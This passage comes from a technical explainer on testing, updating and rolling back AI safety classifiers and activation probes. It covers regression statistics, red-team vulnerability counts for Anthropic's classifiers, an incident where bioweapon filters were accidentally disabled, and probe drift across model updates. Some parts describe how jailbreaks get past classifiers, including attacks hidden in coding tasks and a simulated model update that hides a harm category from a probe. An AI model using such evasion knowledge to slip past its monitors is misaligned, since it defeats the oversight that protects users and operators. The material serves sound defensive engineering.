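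In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from version to version. Each step was acceptable on its own, but every two consecutive steps lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. The table gives the final sensitivity and specificity, in percent.

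| New version compared with | Steady decline | Ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8 / 78.7 | 69.7 / 69.7 |
| The last approved version | 71.5 / 71.9 | 80.1 / 80.1 |
| The initial version | 77.9 / 77.8 | 74.9 / 74.9 |
| All approved versions | 77.8 / 78.1 | 79.9 / 79.9 |

Comparing with the last approved version allowed both measures to fall by about 7 points during the steady decline. Comparing with the initial version prevented this, but once the classifier had improved, later versions could lose most of the gains and still be acceptable. Comparing with all approved versions worked well in both simulations, but it can delay good updates. When every proposed version was a large improvement, specificity averaged 75.3% over the whole run under this rule and 77.0% under the comparison with the last version. For a safety classifier, such a delay would leave a known jailbreak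 open for longer.

A limit of 5 points below the best approved score would have kept Sangfor's classifier at 91.65 or above on classical Chinese in every later version. But the best of many noisy scores is probably partly luck, so the limit slowly becomes stricter than intended. The operator could instead fix a reference score when a class enters the suite and raise it only after confirming an improvement on new prompts.

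*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that the usual guarantees against wrong approvals assume that the data don't change over time. A frozen suite meets this condition, but the guarantee then covers only the kinds of prompts in the suite, so live traffic still requires fresh tests.

### Separate limits on misses and wrong blocks

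Sangfor's limits apply to F1, which combines two kinds of error with different consequences. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a classifier that misses 9.5% of attacks and never blocks a harmless prompt has an F1 of 95. So does one that catches every attack and blocks 10.5% of harmless prompts. Both would meet the rule's requirement for the new threat, even though the first might be too dangerous to release and users might find the second too annoying.

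If each category has its own limit on lost recall, the operator can set that limit according to the harm at stake. Losing 2 points of recall on gambling may be acceptable if the update closes a serious gap elsewhere, but the same loss on biological weapons probably isn't. The operator also needs to limit wrong blocks for each major use as well as for traffic overall, because a small overall increase can fall entirely on one group of users.

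Anthropic accepted more wrong blocks when it released the classifier it had trained after Amazon's report on Fable 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that researchers at a US government testing center had called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". That describes how well the safeguards stop attacks, not how often they block harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests kept triggering Fable 5's safeguards while Anthropic was tuning them, and that some sessions stopped mid-task. An operator that limits only misses could make the classifier stricter every round, and each version would still pass the release test.

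### How many tests it takes

Limits mean little if the test sets are too small. Suppose a new version catches all 300 prompts in an attack class. If its true miss rate were p, the probability of this result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰,

which is 5% when p is about 1%. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher than about 1%. In general, n tests without a miss give an upper bound of about 3/n, so it takes 3,000 tests to get the bound down to 0.1%. A single miss among 300 raises it from 1% to 1.6%.

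This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. If a language model wrote all 300 as variants of three caught attacks, the classifier will tend to catch or miss all the variants of an attack together, and the uncertainty is much larger than calculated. So 100 attacks written by different people may be better evidence than 1,000 variants of one attack.

Wrong blocks are so rare in a good classifier that measuring them takes far more data. To distinguish a false positive rate p₁ from another rate p₂, each version has to process about

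n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

harmless conversations. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 0.05% and 0.10%, n is about 47,000 per version. Distinguishing 1% from 2% takes only about 2,300.

If nearly all traffic is harmless, reviewers only need to check the conversations each version flags, rather than all 47,000. They would find about 24 wrong blocks by the better version and 47 by the worse one. This doesn't work for misses, which are among the conversations that neither version flagged.

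Running both versions on the same conversations can further reduce the number of conversations needed, because only those on which the versions disagree affect the comparison. In the best case, the worse version wrongly blocks every conversation that the better one wrongly blocks, plus an equal number of others. About 16,000 conversations would then be enough.

### Testing the flips

McNemar's test is the standard method for comparing two versions on the same prompts. It uses only the flips. Let b be the number of negative flips and c the number of positive flips. If the update made no overall difference, a flip is equally likely to go either way, and

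χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. In the earlier example with 1,000 old attacks, the update caused 30 negative and 40 positive flips. This gives χ² = 100/70, or 1.4, so the gain of ten catches could easily be chance. If the same gain had come from ten positive flips and no negative ones, χ² would be 10, which is strong evidence of a real improvement.

The test only compares the number of negative flips with the number of positive flips. If there are 300 of each, χ² is zero, even though attackers have gained 300 working prompts. Someone should therefore read the negative flips before release, whatever the test result, and look for a shared technique or topic.

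A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't prove that a version is safe to release, since a small test set can easily miss a large loss. Feng, Emerson and Simon therefore treat an update as unacceptable until there is evidence that it is acceptable. Suppose 12 of the 300 prompts in a class flip from caught to missed and three flip the other way. Recall has fallen by 3 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 5.5 points. If the limit on lost recall is 5 points, Sangfor's rule would accept this version because it compares the measured scores directly. The stricter approach would reject it because the interval includes losses of more than 5 points.

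### False alarms from many attack classes

A suite with 20 attack classes requires 20 comparisons per version. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the results are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

If a suite runs independent tests on 40 classes, each with a 5% false alarm rate, a version with no real regression has an 87% chance of showing a significant loss in at least one class. An operator who blocked every release with a significant loss in any class would reject most good versions, and staff might soon start to ignore the alarms.

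The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of classes, so each test uses a threshold of 0.25%. This brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5%, but makes real losses harder to detect. A split of 12 negative and three positive flips has about a 3.5% probability if nothing has changed, so it would count as a regression in a single test but not after the correction. With 17 flips, at least 15 would have to be negative to count as a regression after the correction.

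It is often better to test every class at the 5% level, then use fresh prompts to retest any class that fails. An unchanged class fails both tests only 0.25% of the time, which again gives about a 5% chance of a false alarm across all 20 classes. The first test remains sensitive, and the operator collects more prompts only for the classes that fail it. The retest needs fresh prompts because rerunning the same ones would mostly reproduce the first result.

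Regression tests take time, which delays the response to an emergency. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) therefore allows signatures for known attacks to be released quickly but calls for additional validation of retrained models, because retraining can change what they detect in unexpected ways.

### Four versions tested by human attackers

A suite contains only attacks someone has already thought of, so operators also hire red-teamers, people who try to break the system in new ways. The best public comparison of successive classifiers under such testing is *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026. Red-teamers tried to get four systems to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five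 questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

The intervals in the table aren't from Anthropic. They treat the vulnerabilities as rare, independent events.

| System | Guarded model | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 100,000 queries (95% interval) | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and answer classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 (1.0–3.2) | 0.073% |
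| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 (0.1–3.2) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 (0.3–2.1) | 0.036% |
| Production system | Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 (0.01–2.8) | 0.050% |

The rate falls from 1.9 to 0.5, but all the intervals overlap. If the oldest and newest systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favorable to the newest would occur about 15% of the time. The three newer systems are all exchange classifiers, which evaluate the request and answer together. Combined, they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a gap this large between them and the oldest system would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that exchange classifiers are harder to break, but the counts are far too small to rank the three newer systems. It would take over two million queries per system to reliably detect a rate half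 that of the oldest system.

For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, raised the maximum reward to $35,000, and paid more for attacks that worked on many questions and drew detailed answers. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, in which case the newer systems are better than their rates suggest. But the new questions may have been easier or harder to get answered, and nobody can separate these effects afterwards.

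The guarded model changed too, from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues don't think the difference between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 mattered much, because earlier work had found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifier. They also counted queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the program for other purposes. A classifier that refuses less can therefore exclude more participants, which changes the number of queries used to calculate the rate.

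The time needed to find an attack is a less clear measure. Participants found four attacks that got the oldest system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Bounty participants found none for the two-stage system, but experts outside the program did, with great effort and automated tools. About 1,736 hours of attempts on the production system produced none. Whether an attack is found depends on who is looking and for how long, so the experts' success against the two-stage system is a reason for caution about the production system.

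The production system's refusal rate was 0.050%, slightly worse than the two-stage system's 0.036%. A rule against any increase in refusals would have blocked the production system's release, even though it needed only about an eighth as much computation. The two rates come from traffic to different models, so part of the increase may reflect differences in what users asked.

An operator could make such comparisons more reliable by having the same red-teamers attack the old and new versions in the same weeks, with the same questions and rewards, and without knowing which version they face. The operator should then try every attack that works on one version on the other. This would give paired results, which need fewer attacks than separate counts to detect a difference. Cunningham and colleagues report no such paired comparison.

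They recommend regular human red-teaming alongside automated tests. Developers can run synthetic tests quickly and often, but relying on them alone may improve the classifier only on a limited set of cases. The operator can then add successful attacks from each red-teaming campaign to the suite, as long as it keeps some of them out of training.

### Testing the whole service

Cunningham and colleagues also found that infrastructure bugs can act as jailbreaks. Even a perfect classifier is useless if the service never calls it, cuts off part of the conversation or ignores the result. They therefore recommend testing the system end to end in every environment where it runs.

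Anthropic later found a serious case of this kind in its own service. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a setting meant only for internal use had switched off the classifiers that block biological weapons content on the platforms where contractors rate the company's models. The classifiers stayed off from May 2025 to April 2026, while about 50,000 people generated 133 million exchanges. The same setting also switched off the logging of flagged traffic, so nobody could find the missing blocks without searching the original transcripts.

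Anthropic later used a model to search those transcripts, and the model marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic concluded that other similar problems were now more likely to exist.

No regression suite that tests only the classifier could have found this fault, because the classifier was working. The operator has to send some known attacks through every route that reaches the language model, including internal tools and contractor platforms, and check that the service blocks them and records each block. Repeating this check every day, not only at each release, would also reveal changes to settings between updates.

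## When the model beneath the classifier is replaced

A classifier can start to fail although nobody has changed it or its settings, if it depends on another model that the operator replaces. Some safety classifiers don't read text directly. They read an embedding, which is a list of numbers that another model computes to summarize a text, or the activations that the guarded language model produces as it processes a conversation. The simplest classifier of this kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

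s(x) = w · x + b.

The probe's weights are valid only for the model that produced its training data. If one coordinate tends to be high for questions about weapons, the probe may learn to give it a large weight. In a new model, the same coordinate may respond to something else. The probe still returns a score, and the software raises no error.

### A rotation in two dimensions

Suppose a probe has weights (1, 0), bias b = 0 and a threshold of 0.6. The operator then installs a new embedding model that rotates every embedding by 30°.

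| Request | Old embedding | Old score | New embedding | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | (0.39, 0.92) | 0.39 |
| Harmless A | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | (−0.24, 0.97) | −0.24 |
| Harmless B | (0.28, −0.96) | 0.28 | (0.72, −0.69) | 0.72 |

The harmful request now scores below the threshold and gets through, while the probe blocks harmless request B. No threshold can fix both errors, because B now scores higher than the harmful request. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would block the harmful request and still let harmless request A through, but B would stay blocked. The new embeddings still contain all the information the probe needs, so turning its weights by the same 30°, to (0.87, 0.50), restores every old score.

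A rotation often does less damage in real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) considers the case where harmful and harmless items form two equally round clouds and the probe's weights point from one center to the other. A rotation by θ then multiplies the separation between the clouds' scores by cos θ, so a 30° rotation leaves 87% of it. The loss is smaller if part of the rotation is in directions at right angles to the weights, because movement in those directions doesn't change the score.

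### Simulated drift in a toxicity classifier

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, March 2026) reported a much worse failure in toxicity classifiers. The study used 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, from Civil Comments, a collection of about 1.8 million news-site comments that crowdworkers rated for toxicity. Two small Qwen models turned each comment into an embedding of 896 or 1,024 numbers, depending on the model, scaled to length 1. A linear classifier then learned to recognize toxic comments from their embeddings.

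The researchers simulated updates to the embedding model by altering the test embeddings rather than replacing the model. They added random noise to every coordinate, added one fixed vector to all embeddings, or rotated them. They measured the damage by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

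The classifier's AUC was 0.85 to 0.90 at first. Drift of size σ < 0.01 (for noise, σ is the standard deviation per coordinate) lowered it by less than 5%, but drift of size 0.028 lowered it to 0.50. Confidence scores gave little warning. The average probability the classifier assigned to its chosen label fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, while accuracy dropped to 52%. In 72% of its errors, the classifier was more than 80% confident. Confidence grows with an item's distance from the decision boundary, and noise can move an item far onto the wrong side.

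Sahoo and colleagues equate a σ of 0.02 with a rotation of about 1°, but for random noise this is far too low. The noise affects each of 896 coordinates, so its total length is about

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6,

which turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31°. The sharp drop between 0.01 and 0.02 therefore corresponds to rotations of roughly 17° to 31°. The result for the fixed vector is also hard to explain. Adding the same vector to every embedding changes all scores by nearly the same amount. That could push every comment across the threshold, but it should hardly affect their order, which is all that AUC measures. The study nevertheless reports an AUC near chance for this kind of drift too.

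Real updates can move embeddings just as far. In a preliminary run by Tsatsos, the same prompt's activations differed by about 16° to 38° between a base model and a successor trained on another model's answers. But random noise moves every text in its own direction and can push two almost identical insults far apart, whereas a real update applies one new function to all texts, and similar texts tend to move together. Sahoo and colleagues warn that their drift may not resemble real updates. Their finding about confidence is more useful to an operator than the size of the collapse.

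They also conclude that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, makes toxic comments harder to separate. However, their tuned model had 4 billion parameters and their base model 0.6 billion, so the tuning may not be the cause.

### Probes carried across real updates

Losses were smaller in tests on real models. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to each model's two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's answers. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the AUC on XSTest, the set of prompts with alarming words, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted by the cosine formula.

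Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning a model degraded probes much more often than quantizing it did. The study tested four kinds of probe on two models after up to 12 updates. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA did so in 43%, and fine-tuning a quantized model in 54%. Across all updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal data, 36% for probes that detect harmfulness, and 8% for probes that detect requests the model should refuse.

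Part of the difference between the two studies may come from which tokens their probes read. Duan's probes use only the last token of the prompt, while Tsatsos averages over the last eight. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes for a text's authorship transferred between base and final models with little loss when they read the tokens of the text, but did less well at the final position, where the model forms its answer. Averaging over the text may therefore keep a probe usable for longer, but the studies also differ in their models, data and tasks.

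A classifier's threshold can stop working even when its AUC is stable. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with a later public version. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate rose or fell by a factor of two or more, although no AUC changed by more than 0.006. The table gives some of the results.

| Model update | AUC | False positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught |
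|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat | 0.917 → 0.911 | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% |
| OLMo-2, base to first tuned version | 0.973 → 0.976 | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, chat | 0.981 → 0.981 | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% |
| OLMo-2, last tuning step | 0.986 → 0.986 | 1.1 | 83.1% → 83.5% |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978 → 0.973 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% |

In the first row, the false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1%. The ratio in the table is slightly higher because it is an average over many random splits of the data. In the last row, the probe flagged almost no harmless prompts but missed nearly two-thirds of the harmful ones. This was the only comparison in which the probe became too permissive, and one case is too few to estimate how often that happens. In some of the updates, including two in the table, the text around each prompt changed along with the weights, so the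 weights alone may not explain the shift.

Safety training can raise a probe's false positive rate more than general training does. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on a safety data set, the false positive rate at the worst layer reached 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after the same amount of training on general instructions. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts toward the side the probe classifies as harmful. Retraining the guarded model to refuse more attacks may therefore cause its probe to block many harmless prompts.

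### Cheap to run, tied to one model

Operators accept this dependence because probes reuse the guarded model's activations and so add almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* reports that linear probes perform about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the guarded model's size.

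The saving brings extra work each time the model is replaced. The operator has to run labeled conversations through the new model, choose which layers to read, fit the weights, set the threshold and repeat the regression tests. Fitting a linear probe is quick, but the operator must still have the conversations as text, because activations saved from the old model can't be used to train a probe on the new one. An operator who deleted caught attacks for privacy reasons and kept only their embeddings could not refit the probe.

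A provider that hosts fine-tuned versions for many customers has to do this work for each version. Duan trained a model to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available before testing. When the operator could recheck only 30% of the probes, ranking them by these predictions found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods did. The ranking helps decide what to test first, but a probe with a low predicted risk can still fail.

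### Finding the damage

The quickest check, which needs no new labels, is to run stored harmless prompts through the new model and see how many the probe flags. A similar check by Shire and Kim estimates the false positive rate from the mean and spread of the harmless scores. It detected 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved and correctly cleared 90% of the others. A check based on AUC detected only 2% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved.

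Harmless prompts can't reveal every loss of detection. Shire and Kim also simulated an attacker who controls the model update and tries to hide one category of harm from the probe. For one of three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five attempts without setting off either check. A test on 47 to 99 labeled harmful prompts per category exposed all three successful attacks. The operator has to keep such prompts secret, because an attacker who knew them could train the model to pass the test.

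### Comparing the remedies

Retraining the probe on the new model's activations is the most dependable remedy. In Duan's tests on 42 damaged probes, retraining recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. The information was usually still present after the update, as in the two-dimensional example.

If only the scale of the scores has changed, resetting the threshold may be enough. Shire and Kim reset it using 1,000 harmless prompts and brought the false positive rate back to within about 4% of its target on average. Detection doesn't always recover fully. When Mistral-7B was updated from its base to its chat version, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts after the reset, down from 39.6% before the update. The stored prompts also need protection from poisoning. Replacing ten of the 1,000 with high-scoring harmful prompts raised the threshold so far that the probe caught less than 2% of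 harmful prompts.

Pinning the embedding model means keeping the old version running for the classifier while the rest of the system changes. The same text then keeps the same score, and the operator can retrain at a convenient time. This works well when the embeddings come from a small separate model that the operator hosts. But an outside provider may retire its model, and an old model may represent new languages or subjects poorly. If the classifier is a probe on the guarded model itself, pinning would mean running the old language model alongside the new one, which could cost far more than running a separate classifier.

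Another approach is to translate the new activations into the old coordinates. The operator runs the same unlabeled texts through both models and fits a matrix A that maps each new activation to the old one. The probe then computes

s = w · (A x_new) + b.

In the two-dimensional example, A turns every embedding back by 30°. Duan reports that this kind of alignment repaired all 111 damaged probes in one set of tests, but a repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70. In a stricter test by Shire and Kim, the false positive rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with a general linear map, and in 13 with a map restricted to rotations and reflections. An operator who aligns the activations therefore still has to check the threshold.

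Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid fitting a map. They choose a fixed set of example texts, called anchors, and describe every new text by its angles to them:

r(x) = [angle(x, a₁), …, angle(x, a_k)].

These angles stay the same if the new model's activations are a rotation of the old ones. The method can also move a probe between models with different numbers of coordinates. On two safety data sets, moving a probe to another model lowered its AUC from 0.949 to 0.864 and from 0.875 to 0.836. On GPT-OSS-20B, a model from a family outside the original group, the probes reached an AUC of only 0.575 and 0.669. After LoRA fine-tuning of the same model, ordinary probes lost an average of 5.1 to 9.7 points of AUC, while anchored probes lost 0.3 to 3.6. Anchors could help until the operator has labels for a new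 model, but these results are so uneven that the probes would still need testing.

Anthropic's production system pairs the probe with a separate classifier that reads text. That classifier's weights and inputs don't depend on the guarded model's activations, but it also needs a test when the model is replaced, because the new model may write its answers differently. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than using either one alone.

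In a two-stage system, the second classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe flags. A model change that lowers the probe's scores therefore weakens both stages, and one that raises them can overload the second stage with harmless traffic. Until the operator has refitted and tested the probe, sending every exchange to the second classifier is safer, though it temporarily takes more compute.

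## Versioning, staged release and rollback in deployed services

After a new classifier passes its tests and replaces the old one in a running service, the operator may still need to undo the change within hours. To do that, they have to know exactly what was running before. If they restore the old weights but keep the new threshold or embedding model, they get a combination that nobody has tested.

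### What a version has to record

Each version's record should include everything that can change the classifier's verdict on a given text, and everything the operator would need to train it again.

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Retraining on the same data gives a slightly different classifier, with flips of its own |
| Training-data snapshot | Nobody can trace a poisoned submission and its variants |
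| Threshold for each category | The restored classifier runs at the wrong error rates |
| Policy text | Reviewers can't tell whether a disputed block was a mistake or followed the rules of the time |
| Category list | Customers' software may act on a label whose meaning has changed |
| Preprocessing | The live classifier reads different text from the one in the tests |
| Underlying model | A probe receives activations that its weights don't fit |

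Preprocessing is easy to overlook. Perspective API, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity, scored only the first 501 characters of each text. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the documentation did not mention this limit. An insult after the limit had no effect on the score, and a customer who tested the service only on short comments would not have noticed.

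Changes to the category list can also surprise customers. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes a model that added two categories for advice on wrongdoing, one for violent acts and one for wrongdoing in general. A customer who blocked everything the model flagged would have started blocking a new kind of text without changing any code.

Keeping a training-data snapshot can conflict with a duty to delete personal data. The operator can partly resolve this by deleting the text but keeping an identifier and a cryptographic fingerprint (a short code computed from the record) for each record. The operator can still check whether a particular submission was in the training set but can't train the same version again, which is one more reason to store the weights.

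Every logged verdict should include the identifier of the classifier version that produced it. After a bad release, the operator can then find the content that version wrongly blocked and keep its labels out of the next training set.

### From shadow deployment to full release

In a shadow deployment, the new version scores live traffic and the service logs its verdicts, but the old version still decides what to block. Both versions process the same requests, so reviewers can concentrate on those where the verdicts differ. Attackers can't probe the new version because nothing they see depends on it. Cunningham and colleagues used a shadow deployment to measure the flag rate of Anthropic's production system.

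The operator has to pay to run two classifiers during this stage. The new version's blocks are not enforced, so the test cannot show whether users would complain about them or reword requests to get around them. Conversations also continue past the point where the new version would have stopped them, so it may flag the same conversation several times, which makes its flag rate look higher than it would be after release.

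The next stage, often called a canary release, is to apply the new version's decisions to a small share of traffic. The operator should assign whole accounts to it rather than single requests. If each request had a 50% chance of reaching either version, an attacker who sent the same prompt three times would have an 88% chance of reaching the more lenient one at least once.

Sending a small share of traffic to a new version quickly reveals gross faults. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and the new version classifies 1% of them, or 10,000. At the expected flag rate of 0.05%, it would flag about five. The operator could set an automatic stop at 15 flags a day, which would trigger by chance about once in 4,000 days if flags were independent. A faulty version that flagged 1% of requests would reach 15 flags in under four hours.

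Smaller increases in the flag rate take longer to detect. A version that flagged 0.10% of conversations instead of 0.05% would trigger the stop on only about 8% of days. Distinguishing those two rates reliably takes roughly 47,000 conversations per version, or almost five days at a 1% share. Comparing flag rates also does not identify harmful conversations that a version fails to flag.

During those five days, 99% of accounts still have the old version, which misses the attack that prompted the update. That delay is acceptable for a minor jailbreak, but for a severe one the operator may prefer to release the new version to everyone at once and accept more wrong blocks. The operator could also start with new and unverified accounts, where attackers are probably more common, but their flag rate won't predict the rate among established customers.

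At full release, the servers usually switch over one after another, so both versions run at the same time for a while. Each conversation should stay with one version until it ends. Otherwise, the old version could pass a request and the new version could pass the answer, even though neither version would have passed both. The old version should also stay loaded on the servers, because Anthropic can need days to put a new classifier into production, which is far too slow for undoing a mistake.

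### Rolling back without reopening the hole

Rollback means restoring the whole previous version, including its threshold, preprocessing and underlying model. It ends the new version's errors at once but brings back the weakness the update fixed. More attackers may know about that weakness by then, particularly if the operator announced the fix.

As an invented example, suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and 200 attempts at a new jailbreak each day. The old version wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests and misses 90% of the jailbreak attempts. The update reduces the misses to 2% but raises wrong blocks to 0.5%. A temporary rule that recognizes the known wording of the attack would stop 70% of the attempts the old version misses, but it would also wrongly block 100 more harmless requests.

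| Choice | Wrong blocks per day | Attacks let through per day |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the new version | 5,000 | 4 |
| Roll back | 500 | 180 |
| Roll back and add the temporary rule | 600 | 54 |

Compared with keeping the new version, a plain rollback avoids about 26 wrong blocks for each additional attack it lets through. A rollback with the rule avoids 88. That trade-off could be good if the attack yields gambling tips but terrible if it yields instructions for a biological weapon.

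The rule is only a temporary fix, because attackers will probably soon find a wording it doesn't match. Rules also pile up if nobody removes them. Each one needs an expiry date and a test on harmless traffic, and it belongs in the version record because it changes verdicts.

Sometimes the operator can limit the rollback. If nearly all the new version's false positives affect programmers, the operator could restore the old version for coding requests and keep the new one for everything else. But attackers could then hide jailbreaks in coding tasks, as some attackers did against Anthropic's earlier classifiers.

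Operators can also reduce the harm from wrong blocks by passing blocked requests to a weaker model, as Fable 5 does. A programmer whose harmless request triggers the classifier then gets a worse answer instead of none, so the operator can keep a strict version running for longer while preparing a better one.

After a rollback, the operator also has to remove the bad version's training data. This is simple if each version is fully retrained from the base model, but an operator who fine-tunes each version from the last has to return to the weights saved before the bad round.

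### How commercial services name, change and retire versions

A customer using another company's classifier can return to an old version only if the provider still offers it. OpenAI's moderation service has two kinds of model name. OpenAI can point the alias omni-moderation-latest to a newer model at any time. The name omni-moderation-2024-09-26 refers to a snapshot, and OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to lock in one version so that its behavior stays consistent.

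OpenAI's moderation guide uses the alias throughout, so customers who follow its examples get the alias too. A software library from Mozilla.ai also uses it by default, according to the library's page *OpenAI Moderation*. OpenAI warns in the guide that it plans to upgrade the model continuously, so customers who set their own thresholds may have to recalibrate them.

The model seems to have changed much less often than this suggests. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) is dated June 2026 and still presents the September 2024 snapshot as the service's model, so the alias probably went about 20 months without moving to a new snapshot. Customers who rely on the alias still can't count on the next change coming at a convenient time.

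OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models and at least three months for specialized variants, but it may give only about two weeks for preview models. It can shorten these periods for safety or legal reasons. It advises customers to run representative requests through both the old and new models before they switch, which amounts to a small regression test. The list of upcoming retirements included no moderation models, but it did include OpenAI's hosted evaluation tools, which were due to shut down on November 30, 2026, so customers who kept their tests there had to move them.

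Developers don't always replace a retired model in time, even with six months' notice. OpenAI announced the retirement of its previous moderation models in April 2025 and ended access on October 27. On December 4, a developer posted a patch to replace the retired model in an OpenAI module for Drupal (2025), a system for building websites. Software that calls a retired model gets an error message instead of a classification, so its developer has to decide in advance whether to let the content through unchecked or hold it.

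Customers of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails can save their settings, such as filter strengths and forbidden topics, as a numbered version. Requests to Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety specify a dated version of the API. Keeping either version fixed does not by itself guarantee that the classifier's weights stay the same.

Customers have full control over downloadable classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, because the file doesn't change after the download and the maker can't withdraw it. But the maker can't repair it remotely, and attackers can download the same file and test their prompts on it without anyone noticing.

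Upgrading is still risky. Llama Guard returns a short code for the category of harm, and Meta renumbered the categories between versions. The code S8 stood for indiscriminate weapons in Llama Guard 2 and for intellectual property in Llama Guard 3. After an upgrade, software written to block S8 would therefore have stopped blocking weapons content and started blocking intellectual property violations.

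| Service | What the customer can select | What this keeps fixed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, alias | The latest model | Nothing about the model's behavior |
| OpenAI, snapshot | A dated model | The model, until OpenAI retires it |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | A numbered set of settings | The customer's own settings |
| Azure AI Content Safety | A dated interface | The format of requests and results |
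| Perspective API | No particular model version | Nothing about the model's behavior |
| Llama Guard, ShieldGemma | A downloaded file | The weights, for as long as the customer keeps the file |

### What a silent change does to a fixed threshold

Customers of Jigsaw's Perspective API couldn't choose a model version or read a log of changes. At its peak the service processed 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the New York Times used it to moderate comments. Jigsaw had good reason to retrain the model, because slurs and coded language change, but it announced updates only in an online group and said it could not announce all of them.

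In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of classifier updates by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, an existing collection of text openings that researchers use to test whether language models continue them with abuse. According to Hartmann and colleagues' summary, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number labeled toxic fell by 49%. These figures imply that about 20,000 prompts were originally labeled toxic.

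A website that hid whatever Perspective labeled toxic would have hidden about half as many of these texts after the update, although nobody at the website had changed anything. The comparison has no independent labels, so it doesn't show which version was right, and the older one may well have flagged too much. But the website's moderators would have had no warning that their policy had in effect become more lenient.

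The update also invalidated comparisons between studies. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the results of 37 language models in the widely used HELM benchmark, and the models' ranking changed. When researchers compared new scores with ones copied from earlier papers, part of the difference came from Jigsaw's retraining.

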